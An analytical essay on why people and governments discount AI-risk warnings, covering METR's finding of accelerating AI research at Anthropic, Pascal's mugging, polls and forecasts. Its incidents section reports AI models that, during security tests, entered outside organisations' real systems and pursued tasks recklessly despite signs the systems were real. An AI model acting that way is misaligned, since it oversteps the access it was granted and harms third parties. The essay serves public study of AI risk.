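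Exponential growth doesn't last forever. Each wave of COVID-19 peaked, and someone who had extended the March 2020 curve for a year would have predicted more infections than there are people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. It reports that in one year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to reliably completing some that take about half an hour. That is roughly a tripling in a year, or a doubling about every seven and a half months, based on evidence that ends in December 2025.

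### Anthropic at twice the speed

The doubling time can also shrink. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on standard tests in one year as in the previous two.

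The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. To see how much this matters, take the measure with a 24-month lead time and suppose that a capability improving twice as fast doubles in half the time:

| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Share of the dangerous level at which to start |
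|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 1/16 |
| 1.1 times | 5.5 months | 1/21 |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 months | 1/49 |
| 2 times | 3 months | 1/256 |
| 2.9 times | 2.1 months | About 1/3,100 |

The 6 months is only an illustration and METR's measure is an index of test scores, so the last column isn't a forecast. But the starting point varies by a factor of almost 150 between the lowest and highest estimates, so a planner who doesn't know which estimate is right can't tell whether she is early or late.

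METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. This is worrying because better AI could then speed up the research further.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power is growing no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If those also matter equally, tripling the output on the same computers takes 3 × 3 = 9 times the labour.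 Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times the labour, which she raises to very roughly 10 times because good ideas get harder to find. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Her figure of 10 is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but such impressions can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when in fact they had taken 19% longer. (The tools were much weaker then.)

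There are other reasons to doubt the estimate. It covers tasks with clear goals that a computer can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani add that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better by comparison. Most awkwardly, Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take much of the case on trust.

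Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing to race ahead because it was about to sell shares to the public. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early warning threshold, and METR thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. A company trying to frighten investors into buying would have overstated it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

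Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement since 2023 on three of four measures, so Anthropic's data isn't the only evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI's analysis points to a different cause, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models, as people waiting for visible proof would, could have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only to people who could also see models that Anthropic had not released. He says even METR's team had not expected much of the acceleration.

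Outsiders may not find such changes easier to see in future. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In the terms used above, h may be rising while k falls.

### Muggers, guesses and needless rules

James complained that Pascal's wager lets a large enough stake justify any sacrifice, which gives sceptics a reason to reject the whole calculation. Yudkowsky named a modern version of the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until the reward, even multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal gives to receiving it, is worth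 more than the wallet. Pascal then hands the wallet over.

The worked example is open to the same trick. Suppose the listener thinks a stranger's warning has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. She should still pay the 10 if L is above about 33 billion, and the stranger can easily claim that it is.

Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should pay, but philosophers disagree about why. One answer is that the bigger the promise, the less likely it is to be true. If p falls at least as fast as L rises, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. Another is that Pascal should ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, like the people with a threshold of concern in an earlier section. This rule is simple, but someone who ignores a thousand unrelated dangers because each has only a 0.1% chance has a 63% chance of suffering at least one of them.

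Pascal's mugging is a weaker objection to warnings about AI than it first appears, because the people giving them don't usually rely on tiny probabilities. More than half the researchers in Grace's survey put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of control at 10% or more. A homeowner wouldn't call it Pascal's mugging if a building surveyor warned that their house had a 10% chance of collapsing. The sceptic therefore has to argue that the 10% estimate is worthless.

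Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on. Nobody can check how good that judgement is, because a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting unprecedented events. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that one group's hunch isn't such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage.

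A 2022 forecasting tournament gives some support to the case for waiting. The typical AI specialist who took part put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. An eightfold difference in probability is easily enough to reverse a decision about whether to prepare.

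But the low estimates could be as unreliable as the high ones. The superforecasters in the same tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. A government can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability. If it accepts the other numbers in the worked example and decides never to prepare, it is acting as though p were below 3.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's more useful suggestion is to look for policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates.

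Needless rules can also kill people. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany closed many of its nuclear power stations early, and coal replaced much of the lost electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Voters don't attribute these deaths to precaution because nobody can identify which patients the policy killed. People who demand visible proof can therefore overlook the harm caused by an unnecessary precaution, just as they can overlook a real danger.

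Precautions can even make a later disaster worse. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025, Narayanan objects to measures that try to keep dangerous AI abilities out of the world altogether. He argues that people can build up defences if weak but troublesome models spread, but that if a barrier holds for years and then fails, they will face a much stronger model without that practice. In the worked example, such a barrier would lower p but raise L.

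### The evidence dilemma

None of this shows that waiting is safe. Policymakers still face the "evidence dilemma" from the first section, between acting too early and waiting too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which named the dilemma, included sceptics among its contributors. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor was one of the writers, though contributors didn't have to agree with everything in the report.

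The dilemma would be much milder if good tests gave early warning of danger. The report describes an "evaluation gap": a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. But the report also assessed that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control. That was a reason for some patience in February 2026, though the evidence behind it was already a few months old.

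A United Nations scientific panel gave a similar warning in July 2026, that policymakers might get clear evidence only after their chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is weaker confirmation than it seems, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and his role in both may partly explain why they agree.

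In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is essential to good policy, but they object to setting the standard so high that governments systematically neglect risks that are hard to study. They also point out that industries have used calls for better evidence as a delaying tactic, including tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1990.

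Those examples are fair but selective. The dangers of smoking and climate change turned out to be real, and a list of cases where demanding evidence prevented a foolish rule would lead to a different conclusion. "We need more research" is also not a bad argument just because a tobacco executive once said it.

Casper and his colleagues mainly propose that a government that wants evidence before it acts should start with rules that produce evidence, and this proposal doesn't depend on the history. They list 15 goals for such rules, including making companies document what they build and giving outside researchers access to it. A government that demands proof but does nothing to obtain it has chosen a low k, which is when waiting makes least sense. Anthropic's redactions illustrate the difficulty, because a company that a regulator might want to restrain held much of the relevant evidence and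 decided how much of it the public could read.

### What Cotra and Narayanan disagree about

Cotra and Narayanan's conversation suggests that their disagreement over whether people will be able to see the danger of AI in time matters more than their disagreement over how dangerous AI is.

Narayanan thinks AI has to learn many kinds of work by doing them in real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences, and that this will limit the speed of progress and let people see failures while they are still small. Cotra worries that practice on games, code and simulated tasks, along with use inside the AI companies, might be enough. The companies could then use their best systems mostly to build better ones, and people outside would see little until a very capable system emerged.

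Cotra tested Narayanan's position with a hypothetical 2025 trial which found that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would first tighten other controls, such as checks on who buys the materials. But he could support some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Cotra pointed out that such a result might come in 2027 instead, and that people might then wish they had restricted downloadable models in 2025, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. He replied that such a restriction would need much more evidence, and that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy rules to reduce speculative risks.

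When Cotra asked him why he expected plenty of warning, he said that progress would probably be gradual anyway and that good research could help make it so. Without this assumption, he added, the case for action starts to resemble the claim that aliens might land tomorrow, so we should take costly steps today. The comparison is a reasonable complaint about making policy in a world without much warning, but it isn't evidence that we will get more.

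Under the waiting condition, Cotra and Narayanan could agree on p, r, L and C and still want opposite policies because they disagree about h. With the standing numbers, someone who thinks h is 0.2 should wait and someone who thinks it is 0.8 should not. Arguing about the probability of extinction would not resolve this disagreement.

Evidence can also reduce this disagreement. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could look inside the companies and saw AI taking over broad responsibilities, such as leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

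METR's assessment 18 months later gave part of that look inside. It supports Cotra's fear that important changes can happen within a company before the public can detect them, but it doesn't meet the test she described to Narayanan. METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, where he would expect AI to do well, and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this might change soon. Narayanan could also argue that measurement worked, because an outside evaluator did notice the acceleration.

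Both of them favoured more transparency, and people on either side of the dispute have reason to agree. Suppose h is 0.8, so that preparing now (worth 5) beats waiting (worth 2.9). If better monitoring would reveal the truth sooner and cut h to 0.4, waiting would be worth 8.7. It would then make sense to spend up to 3.7 on monitoring and put off preparing, as long as someone was ready to act on what the monitoring found. Someone who already thinks h is 0.2 has less to gain, but should still spend up to about 1.4 if monitoring would cut h to 0.1, because that would raise the value of waiting from 11.6 to about 13.

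## Whether the account fits the response to AI

Narayanan expected people to see trouble coming, while Cotra feared they might not. By late 2026 there was some evidence about how people respond to AI warnings and to visible incidents. The first two steps of the argument about AI are that people discount warnings that look like hype, and that they take a threat seriously only once they see it. Many of the warnings came from companies that sell AI, and critics called these warnings marketing. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. If both steps were right as they stand, we would expect few people to be worried.

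### Most Americans are worried

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% had little or no concern. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 27% thought the pace of AI development was about right and 8% thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

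*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited people, because a single poll can mislead. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. The resignations and warnings of September 2026 can't explain the rise, because Pew's latest survey was in June 2026, and Pew had already found that 50% were more concerned than excited in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

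People in most other countries feel differently. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the more fearful countries in the same study tended to be wealthy ones where many people use AI every day. If harmless experience calmed people about AI, as it seemed to calm Israelis about going to cafés, we might expect these countries to be less fearful. But wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in too many ways for this to be a strong test.

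### What a worried answer means

Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will end humanity could sensibly tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because the question asks only what AI "could potentially" do. Other pollsters have asked about more definite beliefs. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the results of two more, one by YouGov for Yahoo News and one by Public First for POLITICO.

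| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | Risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
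| The Argument, May–June 2026 | The voter's two most important issues | 6% included AI |

The Yahoo News and Argument polls asked similar questions, but one got almost twice as many worried answers as the other. Half of the worried people probably didn't stop worrying in the eight months between the polls, since Pew's figures rose slightly over the same period. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording and from who answered. YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take polls, and Roser excludes such polls because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, it found 3%. People with a settled estimate should also give similar answers to similar questions, so many respondents probably have no estimate and decide on an answer when asked.

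People can also agree with a statement about extinction without feeling afraid, and a frightened person may still do nothing. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who did put AI in their top two did not think it was likely to cause extinction, and they may have been thinking about jobs.

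Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, think voters treat the danger as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives. This is very close to step 2. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

The top-two question is a harsh test, though, because a voter who struggles to pay her rent and medical bills can put both above AI and still think AI is dangerous. SmarterArticles makes a weaker argument when it points out that AI was missing from the 16 worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. Gallup chose those categories, so we can't tell how respondents would have ranked AI.

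People worry most about harms they have already come across. In another YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own.

Americans have also opposed AI where its harms are easy to see. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that they sided against the centres in nearly all of them. By contrast, a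 protest about AI safety in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, and PauseAI, one of its organisers, knew of no larger one.

This contrast supports step 2 only weakly, because voting takes less effort than marching and those voters had no ballot measure on extinction. The march also took place more than six months before the September warnings, so it can't show that people ignored them, although SmarterArticles suggests it does.

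### Distrust without disbelief

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% of Americans (74 + 73 − 100) were therefore concerned even though they distrusted some of the most prominent people giving the warnings.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets the POLITICO poll as a sign that most Americans believe what AI leaders tell them. But only about half of the people in that poll thought the leaders believed their own warnings. Some of the others may have got the idea that AI is dangerous from academics or films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him.

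Distrust may even increase worry. Someone who thinks AI executives are greedy has a reason to fear what they will build, whatever they say about it. A person who hates being duped can doubt a reassurance as easily as a warning. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, as we would expect if people didn't trust the companies' word.

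Step 1 therefore describes the American public badly. Many people distrust the speakers without dismissing the danger. (Outright denial of AI's abilities exists too, but these polls suggest that it is a minority view.)

The account may fit officials better than voters. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy". According to SmarterArticles, President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax in September 2026. A few powerful people who are afraid of looking gullible could block preparation that most voters want. But Trump also said he was worried about failing to "win AI", and a politician who opposes rules for that reason might find it convenient to call the danger a hoax.

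Party politics also matters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Both groups saw the same progress and could hear the same warnings, so if the fear of being duped and the demand for visible proof are common to everyone, they do not explain why only liberals became more concerned. People may be following politicians they trust, and the best-known opponent of slowing AI down is a Republican president.

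### Experts who have not met the argument

Severin Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that experts are sceptical partly because many of them don't know the research. He surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a danger can deserve attention even if people exaggerate it.

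Field also asked experts whether we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. If Field is right that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains this gap, it is an alternative explanation to both the fear of being duped and the demand for visible proof, because someone who has never come across an argument hasn't dismissed it as hype or asked to see proof of it.

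The numbers are small, however. About 23% of the sample, or roughly 26 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% represents about four people. Some of the 26 were probably safety researchers, who almost all reject the idea that we can always turn AI off. About ten safety researchers took part. If all ten were in the familiar group and none agreed with the idea, then 4 of the other 16, or 25%, would have agreed.

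Familiarity may also result from worry. People who worry about AI read more about how to control it, while people who dismiss the subject as hype have no reason to learn its vocabulary. Only about one in ten of the experts Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

Some sceptics clearly know the arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today and agree that human extinction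 would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

On this evidence, the experts appear to have an ordinary disagreement about the future. But Koçak and colleagues analysed only public statements and make no claims about motives. A guest afraid of looking gullible would probably give a technical reason too.

### Forecasts that were too low

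Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had forecast. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
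| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

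Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd guessed too low, as others did, even though critics had accused him of believing the hype. He gives two reasons for his mistakes other than a fear of falling for hype. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that on this kind of trend a score that doubles from 2% to 4% may next double from 10% to 20%, which resembles the trouble people have with exponential growth. Someone terrified of being duped could have made the same forecasts, so we can't tell from the forecasts alone why people guessed too low.

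Superforecasters had little to gain from talking AI up or down, but they scored worse than the executives. Treating disinterested people as the better guides would therefore have been a mistake in this period. However, progress was unusually fast, which makes people who habitually promise a lot look like better forecasters than they are.

A different way of scoring makes the industry look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. One of the four misses was the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are far too few to establish a rate, and marking each one right or wrong treats a forecast that is six months too early the same as one fifty years too early.

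*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, something they expected after 24 months would take 32. Someone who remembers the missed date will think, correctly, that they exaggerated. But a government that ignored them for that reason would have only eight months more than the scenario predicted.

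None of these forecasts was about danger. Someone can underestimate how well AI does mathematics without underestimating the chance that it kills people, though she may have less time to prepare than she expects.

### Trying to change people's minds

Field's survey included a small experiment that tested more directly whether warnings change beliefs. He randomly assigned each expert to read one of four passages and asked about their beliefs before and after. The passages were an explanation of AI risk by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but he found no statistically significant effect.

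Only 87 experts got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, which is about one point on Field's five-point scale. (His comparison of each person's answers before and after would be more sensitive.) A short text is very unlikely to move experts that far, so Field's result doesn't show that warnings are useless.

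Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but we can't tell whether they preferred Russell or his argument, because Field varied both together. Some readers reacted as step 1 predicts. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and another said the reasoning "smells strongly" of Ray Kurzweil's books about explosive technological progress.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used much larger samples in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. This contradicts the strictest version of step 2, because it shows that people can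 become more concerned about a danger just by reading about it. But the participants only reported their concern in a survey and didn't have to give anything up to act on it.

Neither experiment included a live demonstration of an AI system doing something dangerous, so the results don't show whether seeing a danger is more persuasive than reading about it, or whether people would trust such a demonstration if an AI company ran it.

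The events of September 2026 provide a cruder test. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% did after the warnings. But people could easily have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. SmarterArticles argues that opinion did move, apparently by comparing the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in the POLITICO poll with the 53% who thought destruction likely in the Yahoo News poll. Those figures measure different beliefs, since a person can see a moderate risk of something she thinks unlikely.

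### After the incidents

Step 2 also suggests that people will prepare once they have seen a danger. In 2026 they saw several things that might count.

In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This was preparation in the sense used here, since the company gave up sales before any harm had occurred. It acted on what it had seen in its own model, which most people could not yet see. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but was unsure whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Defenders had about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the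 public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

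These incidents were more visible than any forecast, but like other near misses, they could reassure people who blamed the faulty set-up and alarm those who blamed the models.

Industry leaders responded by calling for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately pace the growth of AI's abilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all publicly endorsed it. But Google DeepMind kept releasing new models, and its release on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

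Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. They announced it on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his resignation can't have prompted it, though the test incidents may have contributed. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

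The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, went further than Congress. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It used its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so in this case a concern about companies misleading people led to more scrutiny of AI's dangers.

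International responses were mostly promises. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

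These incidents and warnings were followed by a lot of activity but few costly safeguards. That is a problem for the simplest version of step 2, in which people act once they have seen a threat. But it may be too early to judge. Only three months had passed since Anthropic's last disclosure, and Congress didn't make flood insurance a condition of many mortgages until the year after the Rapid City flood. We also don't know which of these actions people would have taken without the incidents.

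### Other reasons for moving slowly

If most people are worried and want rules, something besides disbelief may be holding preparation back, and competition is an obvious possibility. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion as companies rushed to deploy AI.

Competition can prevent preparation even among people who fully accept a warning. Suppose a company accepts the worked example's 5% chance of losing 1,000, but thinks its rivals would probably cause the disaster anyway if it slowed down alone. The chance that its own restraint averts the loss might then be only 0.05 instead of 0.3, which makes slowing down worth

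0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2.5,

much less than the 10 it costs. If all the companies slowed down together and the chance rose to 0.3, it would be worth 15 to each of them. This could explain why Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment instead of acting first.

Governments face the same problem, and Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. If so, convincing a government that AI will be enormously powerful could make it less cautious. (There may be some fear of being duped here too, since a country that slows down while its rival cheats has been a sucker, but the arithmetic would discourage it without any such feeling.)

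Lobbying could explain why public support for AI rules hasn't led to their adoption. The Star reports that AI billionaires, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. This spending doesn't prove that they changed any votes in Congress. But politicians should be easier to influence on an issue that only 6% of voters put in their top two, so AI's low ranking may matter more than how many people believe the warnings.

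Many people may also feel that nothing they do will make a difference. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that most American adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway, although nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. Powerlessness fits the combination of high concern and little protest better than disbelief does. A person who thinks she has no chance of averting a disaster has no reason to march, however likely she thinks the disaster is, but she can easily tell a pollster that she wants a law. The data centre votes also fit this explanation, because those voters had a direct say.

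Finally, people who agree about the danger may disagree about the remedy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans generally preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little about who should regulate AI.

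Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious AI's risks are than on whether the government should do more to regulate it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered them. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the alternatives, but Quinnipiac, which has no such stake, found 86% support for independent standards. Disagreement about remedies may help explain why a ban on superintelligence has stalled, but it gives Congress little reason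 to reject milder rules.

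## What helps people prepare before the proof is visible

Rules to prevent a disaster have to pass before anyone has seen it, often based on warnings from people voters distrust. Some remedies make the unseen danger easier to imagine. Others give people better reasons to believe a warning, or protect them whether they believe it or not.

### Twenty-six per cent over 30 years

A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Someone who ignores any risk below 5% would dismiss the yearly figure but not the 30-year one, although both describe the same danger.

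In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether describing the risk of driving over a lifetime would make people more willing to wear seat belts. Some people read that about one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a death. Others read that over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the chance of dying is about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury about one in three. In the lifetime group, 39% said they expected to wear seat belts more, compared with 10% of the others, though people may not do what they say in a survey.

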